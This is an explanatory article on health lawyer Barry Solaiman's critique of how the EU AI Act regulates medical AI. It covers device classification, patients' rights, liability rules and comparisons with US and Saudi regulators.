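# Barry Solaiman on the EU AI Act and the regulation of healthcare AI

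## How does the EU AI Act classify medical AI, and how does Solaiman read it?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties increase with the risk an AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. Medical device law already covered much medical software, so hospitals and manufacturers have to read the two together. Barry Solaiman, a health lawyer who has worked in Qatar since 2017, has examined whether this combination protects patients. He thinks the Act regulates medical AI as a product and does too little for patients and doctors. He developed his own model, the "True Lifecycle Approach", by comparing the Act with American and Gulf rules.

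Solaiman grew up in northeast England and earned a doctorate in law at Cambridge. His thesis was on lobbying reform and campaign finance, according to Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha. He moved there in 2017 to help develop a new law school and became associate dean, but has since left the university. By April 2026, according to BMJ Future Health's *The world can learn from Qatar* (2026), he was an adjunct lecturer at Northwestern University in Qatar, an affiliate of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics and a member of a World Health Organization working group on regulating AI in health. In 2022 Solaiman and Bloom, in *AI, Explainability, and Safeguarding Patient Safety in Europe*, called for minimum standards on explaining what medical AI does. The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, which he edited with I. Glenn Cohen, came out in July 2024. Two months later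 Solaiman and Malik (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, examined how the AI Act would affect the doctor-patient relationship. He also published studies of Saudi and wider Gulf rules that year. He and five co-authors proposed the True Lifecycle Approach in June 2025, and Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, developed it in detail that December.

### Medical device law

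Two regulations from 2017 govern medical devices in the EU. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers devices in general, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue. To sell a device, a manufacturer must first show that the device meets EU requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, and then affix a CE mark.

Software counts as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The evidence of that intention is the labelling, the instructions for use and the advertising (Ebers 2024, *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation*). What the product can do in practice is not decisive. Software that only stores or displays patient data falls outside the MDR, as do lifestyle and wellness applications, such as those that give exercise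 instructions or record a user's weight.

The MDR then sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers normally assess class I devices themselves. For class IIa and above, a notified body must take part in the assessment. This is usually a private firm designated by a national authority. Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR puts software in at least class IIa if it supplies information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment. The software moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

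Solaiman's doubts about this system predate the AI Act. Solaiman and Bloom wrote about wearables, such as the armbands that an English pilot programme used to monitor patients' vital signs at home. The neural networks behind these devices pass data through many hidden layers, and even a specialist cannot work out why a given input led to a given prediction. European device law did little to address this. There were no standards for validating algorithms or for regulating those that keep learning, and half of the developers in the United Kingdom did not plan to seek a CE mark because they could not tell whether an algorithm was a medical device. Solaiman and Bloom proposed minimum standards of explainability, which regulators would raise as the science improved, rather than a ban on opaque systems. They also stressed how much people still do to label data and to train and check a network.

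Two years later, Ebers found much of this unresolved. The MDR does not explicitly require devices to explain their output, and a manufacturer can defend opacity as an acceptable risk if it shows that the benefits are greater. Notified bodies decline to certify software that keeps learning. They insist that the manufacturer freeze the software at some point in its training, and any later change that significantly affects safety or performance requires a new assessment.

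### Risk tiers and the two routes to "high-risk"

The AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring. It allows high-risk systems on the market if they meet certain requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to transparency requirements, and the rest face almost no requirements. Solaiman and Malik count three tiers instead of the usual four because they combine the last two into one "low-risk" category. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which are large models that developers use to build other products.

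Most of the Act's obligations concern high-risk systems. The provider (whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Deployers are people or bodies, such as hospitals, that use a system under their own authority. The system must be transparent enough for them to interpret its output. This partly meets what Solaiman wanted in 2022, but the Act sets no minimum level of explanation, and Solaiman and Malik ask what level would be enough.

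A medical system can become high-risk through Article 6(1) or through Article 6(2). Article 6(1) works by way of Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes the MDR and the IVDR. It sets two conditions, and a system must meet both:

- The AI system is itself a product under one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product.
- That product has to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party.

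For devices under the MDR, the second condition sets the threshold at class IIa. Stephen Gilbert, professor of medical device regulatory science at the Dresden University of Technology, gave manufacturers the same rule of thumb at a January 2025 conference. Clinical Trials Arena reported him as saying that an AI product in class IIa or higher is "definitely" under the Act and one in a lower class is "almost certainly not". He was referring to the high-risk rules, since the transparency duties do not depend on device class.

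Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III, which covers uses instead of products. Two entries concern healthcare directly. One covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health services. The other covers systems used to assess emergency calls, dispatch emergency services and triage emergency patients. Under Article 6(2), but not Article 6(1), a provider can avoid this classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption.

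### Three products

Software that reads mammograms, for example, is a medical device because its maker sells it for finding breast cancer, which is a diagnostic purpose. Rule 11 puts it in class IIa at least, and the maker would struggle to keep it that low because a missed tumour can kill. A notified body must therefore assess it. Because the software is itself the product and needs this assessment, it meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is high-risk. The notified body must then check the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR assessment. The requirements on training data matter a good deal because, as Khan and Saeed (2026) note in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, radiology algorithms typically lose accuracy on scanners and populations that differ from those in their training data.

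Annex III lists emergency triage systems as high-risk whether or not they are medical devices, though they may well be. Software that only ranks incoming calls for an ambulance service might have no medical purpose under the MDR, in which case its provider carries out the conformity assessment alone. Software that uses a patient's pulse, temperature and symptoms to estimate how soon he needs a doctor very probably does have a medical purpose, and then Article 6(1) applies too. Under an amendment of July 2026, the provider of a system covered by both Annex III and Article 6(1) must follow the procedure in device law.

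Wellness chatbots are hard to classify. If a company sells one as a companion for better sleep and diet, with a notice that it does not replace a doctor, the company has declared no medical purpose. The chatbot is therefore not a device, and Article 6(1) does not apply. Annex III does not apply either, because the chatbot does not triage emergency patients or decide on benefits. The company's only remaining duty is to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. The classification changes if the same chatbot takes a user's symptoms and suggests what illness she has. Khan and Saeed observe that the same underlying model can move from the transparency tier into device law once it produces clinical advice for a particular patient. Under Rule 11, the chatbot would probably fall in class IIa or above and so become high-risk. A company that builds such a product on someone else's general-purpose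 model takes on the duties of the provider.

### The gap that Solaiman and Ebers describe

Solaiman's reading mostly fits these results. He writes that most medical devices will be high-risk and that their manufacturers must comply with the AI Act as well as the MDR or IVDR, while wellness apps are unlikely to come under the Act's requirements. In the earlier article, Solaiman and Malik made the point about wellness apps more strongly, concluding that personal digital assistants that may give medical advice fall outside the high-risk tier. They also worried about public health apps of the kind that spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. They were most concerned about cases where a doctor recommends such a product, because the patient then relies on it as part of her care.

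This goes too far as a statement about all digital assistants. One that its maker sells for checking symptoms is a medical device, and probably a high-risk one. The gap exists only where the maker disclaims a medical purpose. Ebers explains that classification follows the manufacturer's stated intention, so a product can serve medical ends in practice and still fall outside the MDR. It then falls outside Article 6(1) too, because the AI Act uses the MDR's definition. His examples are robots that talk with elderly people in care homes, and fitness and nutrition apps. He writes that more and more manufacturers label their products as non-medical to avoid the MDR, but he gives no figures.

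Ebers sets out the limits to this manoeuvre. The MDR requires a manufacturer to state contraindications and the intended patient group, among other things, which makes a fictitious purpose harder to maintain. Germany's Federal Supreme Court has held, in a case about the product Active Two, that a manufacturer may not restrict the purpose arbitrarily, and that if it does, the objective purpose counts. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say, has regularly stressed the manufacturer's own intention, but it has not yet had a case in which circumvention looked likely. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how wide the gap is. Ebers would close it by subjecting all AI used in healthcare to basic rules and an external audit. Solaiman relies on this analysis in 2025, and it improves his account, which now ties the gap to labelling instead of a type of product.

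### The 2024 article and the final Act

Solaiman and Malik's article appeared in September 2024, a few weeks after the Act entered into force, and parts of it still follow the drafts. They refer to the list of product laws as Annex II, but it is Annex I in the final text, which is a harmless slip. They also divide high-risk systems under Article 6(1) into products that need third-party assessment and safety components of products. In the final Act, the need for third-party assessment applies to both. The passage omits Annex III, the other route to high-risk classification, although Solaiman and Malik mention its entries on triage and health benefits elsewhere.

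A more serious problem is how the authors use a list of ten factors, which include the system's autonomy, the vulnerability of those affected and whether they can opt out. They present the list as the way to determine whether an AI system poses a risk, and apply it to a hospital whose patients cannot refuse its only diagnostic tool. In the final Act, these factors belong to Article 7, which empowers the Commission to amend Annex III, and they guide decisions about adding a whole type of use to that annex. The MDR class, not these factors, determines whether one hospital's diagnostic tool is high-risk.

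Solaiman's main conclusions still hold. Most AI devices are high-risk under the correct test too, and the products he fears will escape that classification do so if their makers avoid a medical purpose. The correction matters more for his complaint that providers assess themselves, because a device is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if its class requires third-party assessment. Solaiman also misses that the Commission could use Article 7 to add some health chatbots to Annex III, and that patients' dependence and vulnerability would count in favour of doing so. However, the Commission may add uses only within the areas that Annex III already covers, and healthcare as such is not one of them.

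### One process or two?

It is agreed that manufacturers must obey both laws. In 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the member states' device authorities, and the AI Board, an advisory body under the AI Act, issued joint guidance on the overlap. Solaiman quotes its central point, that the device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems" and that the AI Act adds requirements for those risks. Compliance with one law does not prove compliance with the other, but the guidance encourages manufacturers to combine the work so that one quality system and one technical file can serve both.

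According to Clinical Trials Arena, Gilbert said that firms already complying with the MDR could expect "more of the same". They would deal with the same notified bodies and follow the same process, with more emphasis on transparency about data and a more explicit concern for fairness. This is compatible with Solaiman's reading, since Gilbert was describing the work companies face and Solaiman asks what patients gain from it. If anything, Gilbert's remarks support Solaiman's view of the AI Act as an extension of product regulation.

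The device industry disagrees with Gilbert. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe argued that the MDR and IVDR already set rigorous requirements, and that a second layer adds complexity and may delay patients' access to new technology without raising the standard of safety. Ebers provides some evidence of friction between the MDR and the AI Act. The two laws define terms such as "putting into service" differently, and neither has a clause on which prevails. A device can be medium-risk under the MDR and high-risk under the AI Act. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the AI Act requires them to strike an appropriate balance. This last conflict is smaller than it sounds, because the MDR defines the phrase as reducing risks as far as possible without harming the benefit-risk ratio.

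The association's claim that the second layer adds nothing to safety is hard to accept. The MDR has no detailed rules on whether training data represent the patients a hospital will use a system on, and for mammography software this affects safety. The complaint about capacity is stronger, since Solaiman reports that there are too few notified bodies for the work under the MDR and expects the AI Act to lengthen the queue.

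### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The industry pressed its case while the EU was revising the AI Act in 2026. According to MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into device law. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both laws to keep applying side by side, and its position prevailed. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026.

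The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. For products covered by Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the AI requirements have to come through the law of the sector. The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left the MDR and IVDR in Section A, so Solaiman's statement that manufacturers must satisfy both the AI Act and the relevant device regulation remains correct.

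The dates have moved:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as mammography software | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, none of the high-risk requirements applies to medical products. The Omnibus sets no special date for a triage system that is also a device. On the plain wording, the earlier date applies, because such a system is high-risk under Annex III even if it is also a device. If a manufacturer has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Some of the mammography software in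 use in 2029 may therefore never have been assessed under the AI Act.

Other changes move partway towards the industry's position. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that the corresponding AI Act duties can be lifted, provided that overall protection does not drop. It must also issue guidelines for manufacturers on combining the two sets of rules by 1 August 2027. Notified bodies under the MDR can assess AI requirements under their existing status if their independence and competence have passed review, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". An AI feature that only makes a scanner more convenient to use no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone. Mammography software does not benefit from this change, because it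 is a device in its own right.

Device law's place in Section A is still not settled. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate revision of device law, to move the MDR and IVDR to Section B. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes that move as central to the reform, and MedTech Europe has shifted its lobbying to the proposal. If Parliament and Council adopt it, the AI requirements for devices will have to come through device law, and manufacturers will no longer face two full sets of rules. The wellness chatbot would be no better covered, because a product without a declared medical purpose falls outside device law whichever section lists it.

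## Why does Solaiman think the Act fails patients and doctors?

Solaiman's main objection, which he makes with Malik, is that the AI Act could shift decisions about care from patients and doctors to the companies that make AI systems. They begin with the doctor-patient relationship before turning to the Act.

### Models of the doctor-patient relationship

Western medicine long followed a paternalistic "physician as parent" model, in which the doctor decides what is best and the patient obeys. Courts and professional bodies have since moved away from this. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court described patients as people who hold rights and make choices. Two other models reflect this change: the doctor as "partner", who shares information and deliberates with the patient on equal terms, and the doctor as "service provider", who sells care to a patient who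 makes the final decision.

These models divide power between the doctor and the patient. Solaiman and Malik take a fourth model, "equal disempowerment", from the researcher Mani Shutzberg. In this model, both lose power to market forces. Shutzberg was describing the growth of private healthcare, which promises patients choice but gives the most choice to those with the most money. Solaiman and Malik apply the idea to AI. If neither doctor nor patient can see why a system recommends a treatment, the job of explaining it shifts from the doctor to the manufacturer. Doctors who rely on such systems may lose their skills. A system may also recommend treatment aimed at the longest possible life when the patient would prefer less suffering. If courts come to expect doctors to follow AI advice, the companies behind it will in effect set the standard of care.

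Solaiman and Malik present this shift in power as a risk. They accept that AI could instead give doctor and patient better information for a joint decision, and they offer no evidence from hospitals that the shift has already happened. The AI Act itself would not change the standard of care, which national courts and professional bodies set. Their case against the Act therefore depends on whether it lets companies make decisions that others ought to make, and they find three places where it does.

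### Conformity assessment

Solaiman's first concern is the check before a product goes on sale. He and Malik object that the Act relies heavily, and sometimes exclusively, on providers assessing themselves. Where a third party, called a notified body, takes part, they doubt its independence, because it is usually a private firm and the public knows little about how it works. They expect it to check the Act's narrow provisions and neglect fundamental rights. They also say that fraud went undetected for a significant time under the regime for in vitro diagnostics. Solaiman repeated the objection about self-assessment in December 2025, writing that the process "ultimately amounts to self-certification", although the same paragraph mentions the third party.

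A diagnostic device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, which can refuse it, so "self-certification" is the wrong word for most medical AI. Under the AI Act, the notified body can examine the training and test data and demand further tests, or run its own if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. "Self-certification" does describe software that ranks ambulance calls and falls outside device law, because its provider assesses it alone.

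The doubts about independence are better founded. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, the body examines the technical files of only a sample of products, and the MDR requires an unannounced inspection of the manufacturer only once every five years. The certifiers also have commercial interests. In September 2026 Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing firms, warned that the pending reform of device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). The warning may be right, but testing firms also stand to lose work. If the problem is that companies pay their own examiners, a wider duty to use notified bodies would not solve it. National authorities would have to supervise those bodies more closely.

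### Residual risk and the hospital's duties

The Act requires the provider to identify risks, reduce them and make sure the remaining risks are "acceptable". Solaiman and Malik think this gives the provider too much discretion. They quote Smuha and others, who asked why the provider need not consult the people subject to the system. The final Act does not require this consultation. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and monitor its operation. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and report the problem. The hospital can thus face liability for missing risks that it had no part in accepting.

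For medical devices, a notified body reviews the provider's judgement and the MDR requires the benefits to outweigh the risks, so that judgement is not final. But neither safeguard gives doctors or patients a say, so this part of the criticism is valid.

Solaiman and Malik also complain that hospitals cannot tell what counts as a "serious incident". The final Act defines the term to include death and serious harm to health. For medical devices, however, device law governs the reporting of such harm, and the Act itself requires reports only of breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A hospital can fairly easily recognise a death after a missed diagnosis as an incident, but it is much harder to decide whether software that works less well for one ethnic group has breached EU law. Solaiman and Malik ask how anyone is to make that judgement, and the Act does not explain.

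Solaiman also points out that if an AI system puts the likelihood of some outcome at 40 to 60 per cent, for example, the Act does not settle how much of the reasoning behind that figure the doctor should explain to the patient.

### What patients can do under the Act

Patients are neither providers nor deployers under the Act. Even a patient who uses a system at home is not a deployer, because the final definition excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The information that the Act requires goes mainly to the hospital.

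Solaiman and Malik conclude that patients have a right to complain but no right to object. Anyone with grounds to believe the Act has been infringed may complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account but owes the patient no remedy. Solaiman and Malik expect little from this, because complaints under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, have met with "inaction and paralysis". They overlook that the Act added itself to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions, so patients do not always have to act alone.

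In another respect they concede too much, by writing that the Act recognises a right to request an explanation of AI's role in a decision. Solaiman repeats the point in 2025 with reference to Ebers. Most patients will not have this right, because Article 86 grants it only for decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, which in healthcare mainly covers emergency triage and eligibility for public services. Diagnostic devices usually become high-risk through Article 6(1) instead. The same limit applies to deployers' duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system (Article 26(11)), and to the duty of public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it (Article 27).

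| Protection under the AI Act | Emergency triage software | Mammography software |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to tell the patient that AI is in use (Article 26(11)) | Yes | No |
| Right to an explanation of a significant adverse decision (Article 86) | Yes | No |
| Fundamental rights assessment by a public hospital (Article 27) | Yes | No |
| Right to complain to an authority (Article 85) | Yes | Yes |

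A woman whose mammogram is misread by AI software therefore has fewer rights under the Act than someone whose emergency call is ranked too low by such software. The separate duty to disclose chatbots does not help her, because she never interacts with the software. This gap supports Solaiman's case better than the arguments about self-certification. Health Action International's *Unpacking the AI Act* (2024) called the Act a step forward for patients and counted the high-risk status of AI devices among its strengths, but still concluded that healthcare AI "is left out of protections on multiple fronts".

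Solaiman and Malik also write that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR lets patients object to an AI system's decision. This is too strong, because Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out that patients may have to consent explicitly before an autonomous system diagnoses or treats them. The GDPR also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", though Solaiman notes that courts may have to weigh this right against trade secrets.

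In practice a doctor usually makes the final decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR seems not to apply. The Court of Justice narrowed this exception in a 2023 case on credit scoring, where it treated the score itself as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A patient might argue that medical software also makes an automated decision when a doctor routinely follows its output. Unless courts accept that argument, Solaiman and Malik's criticism holds for most patients.

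### A missed heart attack

The Act does not provide compensation for injured patients, so Solaiman and Malik turn to two directives that the Commission proposed in 2022. In one of their examples, an AI device fails to alert the doctor when a patient has a heart attack. A patient who survived with lasting damage might want compensation.

Under ordinary national law, a patient must prove the damage, someone's fault and a causal link between the two. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made this easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If the patient showed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and a link to the AI's failure was reasonably likely, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the failure.

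Solaiman and Malik doubted that this would be enough. The patient's doctor could not check why the device stayed silent or know that it was wrong, so he probably breached no duty. Without a breach, the presumption cannot apply. The directive would have created no new duties for doctors or manufacturers, and it took many of its concepts, along with their weaknesses, from the AI Act. They also feared that doctors would put their own legal protection before the patient's care.

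The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considered the Act enough to address the risks from autonomous agents. Incidents involving such agents, not medical cases, revived the debate. For now, a patient's claim against her doctor or hospital depends on national law.

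Her claim against the manufacturer looks better. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, became law in late 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers harm to people but not purely financial losses. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes, and the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. If her device is older, the 1985 directive still governs the claim, and it is uncertain whether that directive covers stand-alone software.

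Even under the new rules, a claimant must show that the device was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Solaiman and Malik, writing about the proposal, thought a court might regard an autonomous system's reasoning as beyond the manufacturer's control. They found it unclear what level of safety patients could expect or how detailed a warning had to be. They also thought the cost of expert advice would deter many claims.

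The final directive removes the first obstacle almost entirely. Under its recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The patient can ask the court to order disclosure once her claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and she has shown that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

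It must still be decided whether the device was as safe as expected. No device detects every heart attack, and a manufacturer that disclosed its error rate will argue that this heart attack was one of the expected misses. The claimant will probably need an expert to answer that argument.

The directive presumes a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. But the AI Act's high-risk requirements have been delayed and will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, an injured patient can rely on a breach of the MDR to trigger the presumption, but not on a breach of the Act's rules on training data or human oversight.

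Solaiman and Malik's more basic objection is that both directives help patients only after harm has occurred. This is true of all liability law, but the prospect of paying damages also gives manufacturers a reason to test their products properly beforehand.

### An AI Bill of Rights

In *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, Solaiman (2025) argues that the Act tries to create trust by reducing risk, but that trust in healthcare also depends on personal relationships, openness and what people believe about the intentions behind a technology. He proposes a Bill of Rights for AI in healthcare that would give patients rights before anything goes wrong and make clear to patients and doctors what to expect from AI.

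By December 2025 Solaiman had set out what it might contain. He would add it to the patient charters that many countries already have, with provisions on:

- informed consent
- an explanation for the use of AI
- transparency and the use of patients' data
- opting out of AI "where appropriate human alternatives exist"
- redress, for example through a hospital AI committee that could settle a complaint or pass it on

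The first two rights would help the mammography patient, to whom the Act gives neither notice nor an explanation. The right to opt out is more limited because it would not apply where there is no human alternative. That may be the case at the kind of hospital Solaiman and Malik worried about in 2024, where patients cannot refuse the only diagnostic tool. The charter's effect would also depend largely on its legal status, since a charter that no court enforces would leave patients about where they are now.

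In *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights*, van Kolfschooten (2024) would put the rights into EU law, arguing that the EU's growing role in regulating medical AI makes national laws insufficient to protect patients. Her charter includes a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*. An EU charter could give patients in every member state the same protection, which Solaiman's approach of updating existing charters cannot guarantee. But it would be harder to adopt because the EU treaties leave the organisation and delivery of medical care to the member states.

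Thomas Ploug and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a 2025 commentary, *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*. According to the Royal Society of Medicine, the rights they propose include explanation, consent and a second opinion.

I. Glenn Cohen and others propose an appeals procedure instead of a list of rights. As Solaiman describes it, a patient could appeal against an important AI decision, such as one that gives another patient priority, and a doctor or patient could contest a doubtful diagnosis. Human experts would then review the particular facts of the case. Dubai already requires an appeals process for AI in healthcare, and Solaiman suggests that this proposal could show how to put such requirements into practice. He presents the Bill of Rights as another approach, which offers redress through the hospital committee. An appeal suits decisions that can wait,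 such as a place on a surgical list, but it would come too late for the patient with the heart attack.

Evans (2023), in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, is sceptical of all such bills. She criticises the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and argues that general rules for AI fail when they ignore the setting in which people use it. Solaiman's version avoids part of this objection because it covers only healthcare. But healthcare settings also vary, and a consent rule that works for a planned scan may not work in an emergency department.

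### Should product law do the work of medical law?

A defender of the Act can reply that Solaiman expects the wrong law to protect patients. The AI Act governs products and those who supply and use them, while national medical law governs consent, confidentiality and malpractice, and still applies when a hospital buys AI. A competent patient can still refuse an operation, even if an AI recommended it. On this view, the Act needs no general right to object, and adding one could create two competing sets of patient rights.

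The reply is strong, and Solaiman and Malik do not test it against the patient laws of individual member states. But national law has gaps. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* confirms that member states regulate most patients' rights, but adds that their laws are not necessarily adapted to algorithms. Sweden's Patient Law, for example, entitles patients to information about a proposed treatment, but according to *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence in health*, it is unclear how far this applies to AI-enabled devices. A patient cannot ask for a human reading of her scan if nobody tells her that software read it. Either national legislators or the EU could close this gap, and extending Articles 26(11) and 86 to medical devices would be a smaller step than a new charter.

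Ho and Caals (2024) give a more favourable account of how the Act deals with trust in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*. Examining digital health, they describe the Act as an attempt to create conditions of knowledge in which trustworthy systems can develop and spread. On this view, documentation, logs and instructions can help a patient who never sees them but trusts her doctor, because doctors and regulators can use them to decide whether a system deserves trust.

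Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, are closer to Solaiman's view. Writing about the draft, they objected that the EU equated the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. A system may pass every test and still give a patient reason for distrust, for example if the hospital bought it to save money and did not tell her. A duty to inform patients would at least partly address that concern, which better documentation for the hospital does not.

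## How does he compare the EU with the United States and Saudi Arabia?

Solaiman thinks the AI Act neglects patients, so in *From Bench to Bedside* he compared it with the approaches of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Saudi Food and Drug Authority (SFDA), which authorise medical devices in their countries, to see whether other regulators do better. He drew on his earlier study of the Saudi rules, *Regulating AI-Based Medical Devices in Saudi Arabia* (2024). In his account, the EU has a binding statute that contains little about health, while the FDA has detailed guidance on medical AI that manufacturers are free to ignore. The SFDA mixes binding law with guidance and, he thinks, pays more attention to patients.

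As of December 2026, the three regimes compare as follows on the points he uses:

| | European Union | United States | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Device regulations bind now; AI Act duties for devices start in August 2028 | Device statute and regulations bind; AI guidance does not | Device law and its requirements bind; AI guidance probably does not |
| Scope of the AI rules | All sectors | Medical devices | Medical devices |
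| Route to market | Certificate from a notified body for class IIa and above | FDA review through one of three routes | SFDA marketing authorisation |
| Changes after approval | New assessment if significant | New application if significant, unless an agreed plan covers the change | Notice to the SFDA within 10 or 30 days |
| Monitoring in use | Surveillance and incident reports required | Incident reports required; AI monitoring plans recommended | Surveillance and incident reports required; guidance adds continuous AI monitoring |
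| Bias | Binding duty to examine data, from 2028 | Representative data recommended | Testing on subgroups recommended |
| Patients' rights over AI | Right to complain; few others for users of devices | None in device law | None in the AI guidance |

### The FDA's three routes to market

In Europe a manufacturer hires a notified body to assess its device. In the United States the FDA reviews the application itself, and a manufacturer can apply in three ways:

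- **510(k) clearance.** The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. The technology may differ if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the new device performs as safely and effectively.
- **De novo.** This route is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate.
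- **Premarket approval.** Manufacturers of the riskiest devices must prove safety and effectiveness directly, without relying on a comparison.

Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Of the 950 that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and June 2024, 924 went through 510(k), 22 through de novo and four through premarket approval, according to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*. The software firm IntuitionLabs reports that by spring 2026 there were 1,524 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices, which the FDA does not consider complete.

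Solaiman worries about "predicate creep". Each new device may differ only a little from its predicate, but after several generations the latest may have little in common with the first. His evidence comes from *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter and colleagues, 2023), which traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. Solaiman reports that about 59 per cent of the devices had a predicate that used AI, about 33 per cent had one that did not, and the other 8 per cent were unclear. In one case, a product for assessing breast abnormalities on MRI scans served as a predicate for software for finding brain abnormalities on CT scans.

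The pattern has continued. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The devices cleared through 510(k) relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which (35 per cent) did not use AI.

Despite these figures, manufacturers still have to give the FDA data on how a new device performs. The figures are also not evidence of harm to patients, and Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI component. The testing record is more troubling, because only 33 of the 717 radiology devices with public documents had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers collect new cases instead of reusing old scans.

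### Changing a device after approval

The FDA describes its oversight as a "total product life cycle" approach, which follows a device from design through to clinical use instead of relying on a single check before sale. Solaiman correctly treats this as a way of working within existing law, not a separate set of rules.

For AI, the main tool is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they may have. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a maker of mammography software could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the update only if the software still found a set share of known cancers. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the maker could not use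 the plan to turn the software into a lung cancer detector.

Solaiman calls change control plans "quite innovative" but describes the FDA's guidance documents as still under consultation. That description was already out of date for change control plans. Congress wrote them into the device statute in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. The FDA published its broader recommendations, which cover the whole life cycle of AI software, as a draft in January 2025.

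Manufacturers have been slow to use the plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. Their sample may be incomplete, since the 2024 total was 253 in a later industry count.

The AI Act contains a similar mechanism, which Solaiman's comparison leaves out. Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system do not require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. However, this rule will apply to devices only from August 2028, and notified bodies have so far declined to certify medical software that keeps learning.

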